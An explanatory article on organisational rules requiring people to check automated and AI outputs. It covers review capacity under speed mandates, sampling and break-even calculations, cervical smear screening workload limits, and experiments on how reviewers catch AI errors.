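# Check-the-checker norms: requiring people to verify automated outputs when work moves fast

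## What a verification rule is and why speed puts it under strain

A verification rule is an organisation's standing requirement that a person check an automated system's output before anyone relies on it. A software company may require an engineer to read AI-written code before it is added to the product. A law firm may require a lawyer to look up every case that a drafting tool cited, and a police force may require a detective to find other evidence before acting on a facial recognition match. Organisations adopt such rules largely because someone has to be accountable for the result, and a machine cannot be. The rules become harder to follow as systems produce output faster, because the people checking it cannot read any faster than before.

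Such a rule can also be called a "check-the-checker norm", a label that fits best where the machine is itself a checker. It is not an established term. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in nuclear power and other high-hazard industries, lists the common names for checks of this kind and does not include it.

### The parts of the rule

"Review AI output before use" is too vague to follow. Whoever writes the rule has to settle five things. Take a law firm that drafts court documents with an AI tool:

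1. Which output: every case citation in a document that goes to a court, but not those in internal notes.
2. Which reviewer: the lawyer who signs the filing, by name.
3. What evidence the reviewer must consult: the judgment itself, in a database of court decisions. The tool's own summary does not count, since the same mistake may sit in both.
4. What record the reviewer leaves: a note of which judgments the lawyer opened, and what was wrong with any of them.
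5. What happens when the check fails: the filing stops, and someone goes through the tool's other citations too.

The third item matters most for finding errors. A reviewer who reads only the output can judge only whether it looks right, and text from a language model nearly always does. An independent check starts from the evidence instead of accepting the conclusion first. Watson and Sides list a lack of independence among the common causes of bad checking. The first person passes information to the second before the second has looked, and the second then sees what they were led to expect.

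The fifth item is easy to leave out. Watson and Sides distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one, and note that revealing an error helps only if there is still time to correct it. An insurer that discovers a wrong refusal after the patient has gone without treatment can record the error but do little to correct it. One remedy is a gate, a technical block that stops work until someone records the required approval.

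Vague rules work poorly even in places that take checking seriously. Watson and Sides's firm examined the checks at a British nuclear licensee and found that staff understood the key terms very differently, and that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. The paper also reports finding no evidence on how well the nuclear industry's standard checking techniques work.

### Older relatives

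Banks and public bodies have long used the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must approve a payment or decision before it takes effect. The two-person rule, used in the custody of nuclear weapons, requires two authorised people to act together. Both rules guard largely against dishonest or reckless individuals, whom the mere presence of a second person can help deter. A second signature does not deter a machine's mistakes, so its value depends entirely on how well the signer checks the output.

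Independent verification more closely resembles a rule for checking automated outputs. Watson and Sides quote a definition from a handbook on human performance, in which someone separated by time and distance from the original action confirms the state of a component or document. The handbook contrasts this with peer-checking, where two people work side by side and try to stop an error before it happens. A developer who watches an AI agent and approves each step is doing something like peer-checking, while a colleague who reviews the finished change the next morning is doing something closer to independent verification.

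Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe the "human in the loop" as a person who is responsible for reviewing what a generative AI tool produces and has the authority to overturn it. This definition doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer looks at, what they write down, or whether they ever find anything. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, argue that legal requirements for human involvement, as written, do not ensure meaningful review and give the makers and users of a system a way to shift responsibility onto the person in the loop. They require at minimum that the output be verifiable in practice, which means that the system must allow checking, the user must be able and inclined to check, and the circumstances, including the time available, must permit it. They argue that the weakest of these conditions limits the whole, so a transparent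 system and a competent reviewer will not make up for a deadline that leaves no time to check.

### Two levels of checking

At the first level, a person checks the machine. Often the machine is itself a checker, such as a scanner that searches code for security holes or an AI tool that reviews a colleague's change and reports no problems. The reviewer then has to decide how far to believe the tool's verdict on the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so "no warnings" may mean that nothing is wrong or that nothing was scanned.

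In a second-level check, the organisation tests or audits whether its reviewers find errors. For example, it can place a known mistake (a seeded error) among the real outputs and see whether anyone notices. A process diagram that includes a reviewer doesn't show whether the reviews find errors. As Gan and Gan put it, human expertise is useful because it improves detection, not because a human has approved the result.

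In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that nobody can watch attentively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so designers use an alarm instead. Someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. One traditional solution was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also tick a box marked "reviewed" without taking in what they are approving, so a record of approvals cannot replace a second-level check.

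One could in principle keep adding levels, with auditors for the auditors, but auditing the reviewers takes much less work than reviewing. Auditors need to repeat only enough reviews to estimate how many errors the reviewers catch.

### The vocabulary of failure and measurement

A reviewer can go wrong through automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining it well enough to find an error, as when an engineer approves a 400-line change without opening the files. The two overlap, but even a conscientious reviewer can show automation bias. One mechanism that Hondrich and Ruschemeier gather from experiments is that people look at contradicting information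 without taking it in.

Two measures describe how well the rule works. The detection rate is the share of errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer finds. A claims handler who catches 15 of 20 wrong decisions has a detection rate of 75 percent. Review coverage is the share of outputs that receive any human review, so a team that looks at 700 of 1,000 changes has a coverage of 70 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a typical definition for software. It counts a pull request (a change submitted for review before it joins the main code) as reviewed if at least one person other than its author has formally reviewed it, regardless of how long they spent.

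Neither number means much alone. If errors are equally common in the reviewed and the unreviewed work, then

share of all errors caught = review coverage × detection rate.

With the figures above, the share of errors caught is 0.70 × 0.75, or a little over half. A team that reviews everything but catches only a third of the errors does worse, even though it reports full coverage.

Cycle time is the time from starting a piece of work to releasing it, so a change that a developer begins on Monday morning and releases on Thursday morning has a cycle time of three days. A speed mandate is a management target or order to produce more, or work faster, by a set date. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such mandate in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests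 per head within twelve months, with the help of AI.

### What happens when output outruns the reviewers

Automation multiplies outputs but doesn't make people read faster. Tate and Yang describe a 50-page report that someone with a generative AI tool can produce in 15 to 30 minutes, but that an expert then needs hours to read, correct and rewrite. They estimate that the drafter used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that these shares have now swapped. Their figures come from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, not from measurement, but a simple calculation also suggests that reviewing takes longer than drafting. At 400 words a page, the report has 20,000 words. Even at ten words a second, which is faster than most people read, reading it once would take 33 minutes, before any fact-checking.

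Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, equal to the number of items they review multiplied by the time they spend on each. When more items arrive and the group stays the same size, items can wait (queueing), each item can get less time (thinning), or some items can go through without human review (skipping). These are the only three options, and in practice they occur in combination.

| Outcome | What happens | Where it shows | What can still look normal |
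|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Work waits for a reviewer | Cycle time rises | Review coverage and detection rate |
| Thinning | Each item gets less attention | Detection rate falls, if anyone measures it | Review coverage and cycle time |
| Skipping | Items pass without human review | Review coverage falls | Cycle time, and the detection rate on whatever people still review |

Queueing is the safest of these for whoever depends on the output, since nothing goes out unchecked. But it is also the one that gets punished under a speed mandate, because managers who track output and cycle time will see it at once. Thinning is the hardest to see because the approvals stay in place, and unless the organisation runs second-level checks, the change may never show up in its own figures. Some thinning may be harmless, since a reviewer who used to take twenty minutes might find just as much in fifteen,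 but nobody can know that without a test.

Software companies already report the strain. He et al. found that the load per reviewer doubled at the company with the mandate. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests outpacing reviewers across organisations, which may lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Tate and Yang heard that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go".

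None of this is unique to AI. In a 1970 paper on life in cities, the psychologist Stanley Milgram listed six ways people cope with too many demands on their attention, according to a column on information overload in Communications of the ACM. The first two, spending less time on each input and disregarding inputs, amount to thinning and skipping. The rest are blocking, filtering, passing the burden to others, and setting up specialised institutions to take it on. Organisations try versions of these too, such as letting a tool decide which items a person sees or hiring a dedicated review team.

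An organisation can also have another machine do the reviewing, which some developers regard as progress. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents, under which humans must not review code. Automated review may well catch errors that tired people miss. But where it replaces the human check, the item should still count as skipped under the three outcomes above, because no human reviewed it. Someone has to measure the machine's detection rate to know whether it does the job as well.

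### Bainbridge and Hollnagel on the same problem

Bainbridge saw a contradiction in the supervisor's job. An organisation installs a computer because it does a task better than the operator, then tells the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. She argued that if people must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a rate they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

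The operators Bainbridge described ran plants that did not stop while they thought. A reviewer who must approve work before it proceeds is better off, because the work can wait. A speed mandate takes away some of that advantage, since every hour of waiting counts against the target. The reviewer then drifts towards judging acceptability at a glance, as Bainbridge's operators did.

Hollnagel (2013) argues in *The ETTO Principle* that people and organisations practically always make an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) between time spent thinking and preparing and time spent doing, because they cannot maximise both at once. When throughput has priority, thoroughness gives way through small shortcuts such as "normally OK, no need to check". *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a newsletter for hospitals from Patient Safety Solutions, reproduces two shortcuts from the book that ought to worry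 anyone who adds a second checker. One is to assume that someone else checked the work earlier, and the other is to assume that someone else will check it later. A reviewer who works between an automated scanner and an audit can believe both.

Shortcuts persist because they usually work. Hollnagel retells a 1931 case of a saw operator who lost his thumb after pushing a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done it that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without being hurt. A reviewer who approves a fairly good machine's output without reading it gets similar feedback, since most approvals turn out fine.

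Hollnagel argues that the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness is normal and necessary, not misconduct, but that people are expected to have been thorough when hindsight shows that efficiency was the wrong choice. Reviewers who are required to work fast face the same problem. Their managers welcome quick approvals until one lets an error through, then ask why the reviewer did not take longer. It is fairer for the organisation to decide beforehand how long a proper check takes and for which outputs it will allow that time.

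## Choosing what to check and finding the time for it

An organisation that decides in advance which outputs to check properly will usually find that it lacks the resources to check them all. Managers choose best if they work in a fixed order. They first rank the outputs by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. Then they estimate how often the machine is wrong and how much time and money a check takes. After that, they choose full review, a sample or no review for each kind of output. Managers who start from the number of reviewers learn how much the team can read, but they still have to work out which outputs it should read.

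### Ranking outputs by harm

An insurer might use one tool to draft both claim decisions and internal summaries. If the tool wrongly refuses urgent surgery, a later payment may not repair the damage. If it wrongly refuses a dental bill, the patient is out of pocket until an appeal succeeds. If it wrongly approves a small claim, the insurer loses a small sum, and a clumsy summary wastes a few minutes of a colleague's day. A single rule for checking "AI output" would make reviewers spend time on summaries when they need that time for surgery decisions.

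Whether an error can be reversed can change which outputs to check first. An error is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to notice it in time, and nobody will notice the dental refusal if the patient never appeals. In the opinion piece *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, Myers (2026), the founder of an AI implementation firm, argues that automation still saves time when checks are fast and errors are reversible, but only moves the work to someone else when a check needs scarce expertise or means reconstructing the evidence.

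### Estimating errors and the cost of finding them

To estimate a tool's error rate before it goes live, an organisation can ask its best reviewers to carefully check a random sample of outputs. They should do this separately for each task, because a tool with good overall accuracy can still perform very badly on one task.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. All the models copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error, but they averaged only about 80 percent accuracy when reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. One model got 93 percent of items right across all the work but only 32 percent on reconciliation, so a firm that used its overall accuracy to plan reviews would have assigned far too few reviewers to reconciliation. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than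 real ones, and Ahuja expects the models to do worse on real filings.

The estimate also depends on the answers reviewers compare the outputs with. One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Every automated check on the data passed, and the error was found only because the result looked implausible.

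Myers suggests measuring how long a check takes by timing someone on a hard case instead of the polished demo. He argues that if the hard case doesn't fit into the working day, the automation is not ready.

How much of the output a person has to check depends partly on whether the tool gives any sign of being wrong, which Ahuja calls detectability. If the tool states lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a reviewer can check the least confident answers first and stop at some threshold. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja also tested whether citations were traceable, meaning that the quoted passage occurs in the source. This is a weak test, since a real passage may not support the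 claim.

Ahuja then calculated the review burden, the share of output a person must inspect to keep remaining errors at or below 1 percent of items. Ahuja set the confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Setup in Ahuja's test | Accuracy | Share a person must inspect | Cases within the 1% limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
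| Tool cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus a second pass over its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the reading but did not make the tool more accurate. Ahuja writes that only the self-checking setup breaks the error limit, but the middle setup also broke it in 3 of 20 cases. Skipping half the output on this evidence would be rash. Detectability averaged 0.63 and 0.65 in the two setups that stated a confidence, below the 0.70 minimum Ahuja had set, and on summaries of real filings it was 0.52, barely better than chance. The test is also small and the work of one independent researcher.

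The burden figures are also based on reviewers catching every error they inspect. If reviewers caught only 80 percent of errors, a tool with a 5.2 percent error rate, like the middle setup, would still leave just over 1 percent of items wrong after they had read everything.

### The break-even test

A check is worth making when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of the check.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Say a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes nine minutes per check, so each check costs $9. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and the reviewer finds 80 percent of the errors, one check in 25 stops an error, and checking pays if an error costs more than $225. If only 1 percent are wrong, an error has to cost more than $1,125 for checking to pay.

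A check that misses most errors is rarely worth doing, even if it costs little. At the 5 percent error rate, if a reviewer spends the same nine minutes but finds only 20 percent of the errors, checking is worthwhile only when an uncaught error would cost more than $900. The cost of checking should also include false alarms, since someone has to deal with each correct output that the reviewer sends back.

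"Loss" here means the part of the harm that catching the error now would avoid. For a reversible error, that may be little more than a delay. A wrong refusal may cost the insurer almost nothing, or even save it money, while the patient's loss is enormous. An organisation that counts only its own losses will conclude that it need not check the outputs that hurt other people most. Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value, and for those it is better to require the check outright than to invent a number.

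Full review suits outputs that clearly pass the test. Outputs that fail it even at the highest plausible error rate can go unreviewed. Sampling is useful for outputs that would fail at the expected error rate but pass if the tool were worse than expected, because checking a sample keeps the estimate of the error rate up to date.

### A worked example

The test can justify more checks than the reviewers have time to do. Suppose a team receives 400 outputs a day, of which 5 percent, or 20, are wrong. Its four reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing, or 1,440 minutes in total. A careful check takes 9 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors. The team would need ten reviewers to check every output carefully.

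If the team reads every output, each one gets 3.6 minutes. If such a quick check finds 40 percent of errors, the team finds 8 of the 20.

Alternatively, the team can make 160 careful checks and choose which outputs to check. Suppose that 40 of the outputs are high-risk and contain 8 of the errors, while the other 12 errors are spread among the remaining 360. The reviewers check all 40 high-risk outputs and find 6.4 errors on average. They have time left for 120 of the others, a random third, which contain 4 errors on average, and they find 3.2 of those, for a total of 9.6.

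| Policy | Errors present | Errors found | Errors released | High-risk errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 outputs, quick check of all | 20 | 8 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 400 outputs, careful check of 160 | 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 800 outputs, careful check of 160 | 40 | 14.9 | 25.1 | 3.2 |

The two policies for 400 outputs result in similar total errors, and they would tie if the quick check found 48 percent of errors instead of 40. The stronger reason for careful checking is that the team releases a third as many errors among high-risk outputs.

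In the example, the careful checks catch more errors than the quick read because the ranking picks out outputs that are likely to be wrong, as well as those whose errors would be harmful. High-risk outputs are wrong 20 percent of the time. If they were wrong only as often as the other outputs, 160 careful checks would find 6.4 errors, fewer than the quick read. The team might still prefer the careful checks, because they would catch more of the errors that do serious harm.

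At $60 an hour, finding an error costs about $56 in reviewing time among the high-risk outputs and about $338, or more than five and a half hours' work, among the others. So checking may well pass the break-even test for the first group and fail it for the second.

The load per reviewer doubled at the software company that He and colleagues studied. If this team's volume also doubled, to 800 outputs a day, with the same staff and mix of risks, the 80 high-risk outputs would take up half the available time. That would leave 80 careful checks for the other 720, enough for a ninth of them instead of a third. The team would find about 15 of 40 errors. The number it releases would rise from about 10 to 25, almost two and a half times as many, although every reviewer would be working as carefully as before. To keep the old coverage, the team would need four more reviewers.

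Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, a paper on which parts of a job AI leaves to people, gives a general formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1.

Here *m* is the share of checking that a mechanical test can do at any volume, *V* is the human time available, κ (kappa) is the human time each output needs, and *G* is the number of outputs. In Gan's illustration, a machine can do a fifth of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When volume doubles, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.4. For the team above, which has no mechanical checking, the same doubling cuts the share from 0.4 to 0.2.

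The formula assumes that the time spent checking each output stays fixed, so overloaded checkers can only respond by skipping some outputs. Gan's evidence from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, suggests that they check each one less thoroughly instead. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident.

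### What a sample can show

A sample has to be large enough to contain an error if errors are common enough to matter. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that equal to 1 − *c*, where *c* is the desired chance of seeing at least one error, gives

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p).

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong output, a reviewer needs to check 59 randomly chosen outputs when 5 percent are wrong and 299 when 1 percent are. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives close estimates, 60 and 300.

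These sample sizes are correct only if the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises 80 percent of errors will find them at 80 percent of the true rate, which raises the sample sizes to 74 and 373. The formula also applies only to outputs drawn at random, not to whatever is at the top of the pile or to examples the drafter picks.

The sample size hardly depends on volume. Fifty-nine outputs are enough whether the tool produces 400 a day or 40,000, so sampling is the one kind of review that stays manageable as output grows. But the sample contains a smaller share of the errors as volume rises. At 400 outputs a day with 5 percent wrong, a sample of 59 contains about 3 of the 20 errors, and the other 17 go out. At 40,000 a day with the same error rate, it contains about 3 of the 2,000 errors.

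Sampling can reveal that a process is failing, but it does not stop errors in the outputs that nobody checks. Before sampling starts, someone needs to decide how to respond to a bad result, such as by halting the tool's releases or reviewing every output in that category until the cause is clear. A clean sample does not rule out errors either. If 59 sampled outputs contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent, but it could easily be 2 percent, which may be far too high for decisions on surgery.

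### Why reviewers need spare time

The worked example fills every minute of the reviewers' day. That works on paper, but outputs arrive in clumps and some reviews take much longer than others. Suppose that outputs reach one reviewer at random moments and that reviews average nine minutes, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long). Standard queueing theory then gives the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review:

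time in the system = 9 minutes ÷ (1 − utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 50 percent, an output spends 18 minutes waiting and being reviewed. At 90 percent it spends 90 minutes, and at 95 percent it spends 180. A reviewer who receives six outputs an hour is at 90 percent, and one more output every three hours raises that to 95 percent and doubles the delay. At 100 percent the queue keeps growing.

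Leaving reviewers idle for one hour in ten keeps the delay down to an hour and a half. If a manager fills that hour with more work, the delay grows and reviewers come under pressure to check less thoroughly or skip checks. For the team above, planning to 90 percent of capacity would mean 144 careful checks a day instead of 160. If the reviewers drop 16 of the ordinary outputs, they find about 9.2 errors instead of 9.6, which is a small loss for keeping the queue under control.

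Sharing the queue also helps. If the four reviewers draw from one list instead of each keeping their own, the average time at 90 percent load falls from 90 minutes to about 27, because no output waits behind a long review while another reviewer is free. The team can also start with high-risk outputs and finish with the sampled ones that nobody is waiting for.

The reviewing load can rise even when volume does not. Tate and Yang heard of burnout and high turnover among overworked expert reviewers, and warn that the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust AI-generated content and sign it off quickly. The queue would then shrink because reviewers were checking less carefully.

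### Cervical smear screening and its legal workload limit

In most fields, the organisation decides how many items a reviewer may handle in a day, but in the United States federal law sets the limit for people who examine cervical smears (Pap tests). Laboratories have worked under this rule for decades. Screeners, formally called cytotechnologists, look at cells on glass slides for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. Most slides are normal.

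The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the limit at 100 slides in any 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Someone who screens for half a day may examine only half as many. The laboratory must record each screener's slides and hours, and work at other laboratories counts toward the limit. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months. The regulation describes 100 as an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

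It also requires different amounts of checking for different results. A supervisor must confirm every smear that the screener reads as abnormal. For smears read as negative, a qualified person must re-examine a sample of at least 10 percent before the laboratory reports those results. The sample is drawn at random but must include patients at higher than average risk.

In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gutierrez (2016) describes the figure of 100 as expert consensus. It did not come from an experiment. New York may be stricter. Proposed revisions to laboratory standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, include a limit of 80 cervical slides a day.

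#### How imaging machines changed the count

Originally, a person searched the whole slide. In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which photographs each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, for the screener to examine. If all 22 look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative. If any looks abnormal, the screener must search the whole slide. The screener now has to check the machine's selection and decide when not to rely on it.

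The FDA allowed 200 slides a day with this system and 170 with a competitor's. Both limits came from the manufacturers' trials. Elsheikh (2012) explains how those trials reached such high daily rates in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, a presentation for the American Society of Cytopathology. The fastest ThinPrep screener worked an average of only 4.2 hours a day, and the manufacturer scaled the hourly rate up to eight hours to get 230 slides a day, without allowing for fatigue. In the other trial, no screener worked more than five hours a day.

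Elsheikh also calculated how much time 200 slides a day would leave for looking through the microscope. An eight-hour day allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and using the computer take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

Laboratories counted imaged slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA issued a common method. A slide counts as half if the screener examines only the fields the machine selected, one if the screener reviews it all manually, and one and a half if it needs both. The total must not exceed 100. Gutierrez converts these counts to 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes, which matches a rate of 100 slides in an eight-hour day.

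#### What faster screening did to accuracy

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of speed directly. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory worked with the imaging system for eight weeks. They began at their usual pace, then went as fast as they felt was safe, and for the last two weeks tried to work about 15 percent faster still. The researchers told them the 15 percent increase was an expectation, not a quota.

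Average output rose from 87 slides a day to 118, and time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The screeners gave a full manual review to 20 percent of slides, down from 25 percent. They also reported fewer abnormalities, down from 10.4 percent of slides to 8.3 percent according to the paper, but its figures for the last phase are inconsistent, and the three screeners' individual counts give 8.6 percent. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent. That increase is based on only 11 missed cases in the first phase and 21 in the last, and chance could explain it (P = .08).

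Interviews afterwards help explain the numbers. Nobody had given the screeners a quota, but they set one for themselves, and two used a timer. They stopped looking outside the machine's fields and treated borderline changes as normal. They also stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients and said they could not keep up the pace routinely.

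Under the FDA's later counting method, the 118 slides a day come to only about 83, because most of them count as half. The screeners were missing more while well within the legal limit. The method also makes less thorough work look like a lighter load, because each full manual review that a screener leaves out frees a whole slide's worth of allowance.

A second study followed the same plan with three screeners and the rival imaging system. Elsheikh reports that output rose from 77 slides a day to 114, while the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 15.5 to 10.5 percent. The two studies covered only six screeners over periods of six to eight weeks, and feedback or more practice might have helped them, but two laboratories with different machines got similar results. In a later summary for a pathology magazine, Elsheikh adds that most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at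 least one of the fields the machine had selected. The screeners had these abnormalities in front of them but were working too fast to see them.

The task force that Elsheikh chaired concluded that laboratories should average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, counted by the FDA's method. It also called for a full manual review of at least 15 percent of slides, no more than seven hours of smear screening a day, and mandatory breaks.

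Machines may also have looked better in comparisons with people because the people were working too fast. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* reanalysed three large trials. Machine-assisted screening found abnormal smears at 1.07 times the rate of manual screeners with no limit on their pace, but at only 0.81 times the rate of manual screeners who read at most 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each. An organisation that compares a new tool with its own overworked staff could overestimate the tool in the same way.

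#### How much rescreening catches

The second look at 10 percent of negatives catches very little. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which rescreeners found only 30 percent of the mildly abnormal smears that the first screener had missed, and none of the more serious ones. If the sample were random, a 10 percent review with a 30 percent detection rate would catch 3 percent of the missed cases. Choosing high-risk patients for part of the sample should raise that figure, but it starts very low.

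A weak second check also makes the first one seem better than it is. Renshaw and colleagues write that most laboratories report finding well over 95 percent of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found a rate of around 80 percent. The regulation bases each screener's workload limit on the rescreening results, so a laboratory can allow someone too many slides because rescreening missed their errors.

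Renshaw and colleagues used rapid prescreening instead. One screener looks at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds, then another examines it fully without knowing what the first concluded. The slides still include all the abnormal ones, so the laboratory can see how many the quick look misses and correct its estimate for that. Over 16 months and 51,792 smears at a Montreal laboratory, the full screeners found 85 to 88 percent of abnormal smears overall. Individual rates ranged from 64 to 100 percent, so a laboratory that checked only the average would not have noticed the screener who missed about a third.

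The Welsh screening programme rescreens every negative slide for 60 seconds. *Technological advances*, a review of the programme, explains that experts recommended this over a full-speed rescreen of 10 percent because it was as good at preventing missed cases. At least two laboratories tested the method by adding known positives to the slides. In the worked example, by contrast, careful checks of some outputs beat quick checks of all. Errors are harder to locate among smears that someone has already called negative, and a quick look at every slide beats a careful look at a tenth of them if the quick look finds more than a tenth as many errors per slide as the careful one. An organisation has to measure both detection rates to know which method will catch more errors.

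#### The next machine

Hologic's newer Genius system uses AI to gather the most suspicious cells from each slide into a gallery for the screener. In the FDA's review of the system, screeners identified 81.5 percent of high-grade abnormalities or cancers with Genius, compared with 74.0 percent with a microscope alone, but they also raised more false alarms. Results varied by site, and at one of the four, the detection rate fell from 87.4 percent with a microscope to 77.5 percent with Genius. A laboratory whose screeners already do well therefore cannot assume that the tool will help them.

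*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, by Murphy and colleagues, reports timings from a large commercial laboratory. A review took 70 seconds on Genius and 138 on the older imaging system, and reviews on both agreed with the laboratory's final diagnosis about equally often. Hologic advertises that a review on Genius counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, the same as on the older system. A screener taking 70 seconds per review could complete the 200 reviews the limit allows in under four hours of reviewing time. The regulation still requires the laboratory to spread them over eight hours, but the slide count no longer measures workload as it did when screeners had to search every slide from edge to edge.

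## Designing a check that finds errors

Reviewers can have plenty of time and still find few errors if they spend it reading text that already looks finished. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this kind of check with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Even so, 90 percent of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

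Doctors may take more care with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians made little use of AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they sent. But an edit can fix a message's tone and leave a wrong instruction in place, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. The detection rate depends more on what the reviewer sees first, what evidence is available, what the reviewer has to write down, and whether anyone else checks the draft.

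### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes if they have to think before they see its answer. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but the researchers had it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

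In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, people answered alone and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Some people had no AI. Each participant tried two set-ups.

| Set-up | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
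|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

People who could find the right ingredient about half the time on their own almost never found it when shown a wrong suggestion. Forcing them to think restored a little under half of the lost accuracy.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. Those who answered first had the same information as the no-AI group until the suggestion appeared, so some of them probably had the right answer and then changed it. An organisation can guard against this by recording the reviewer's first judgement and sending any disagreement with the machine to someone else.

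Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so people in those designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Reviewers who think harder will sometimes overrule a correct answer. That risk is worth taking when they check refusals of urgent surgery, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, but not when they check internal summaries.

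Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked their system more did worse on the questions it got wrong. So a manager who asks reviewers which screen they prefer may end up choosing the one that helps them find the fewest errors.

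The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change, although both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient. These results all come from people who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work on meals they would not eat. Professionals have more at stake, but they also have hundreds of items to get through.

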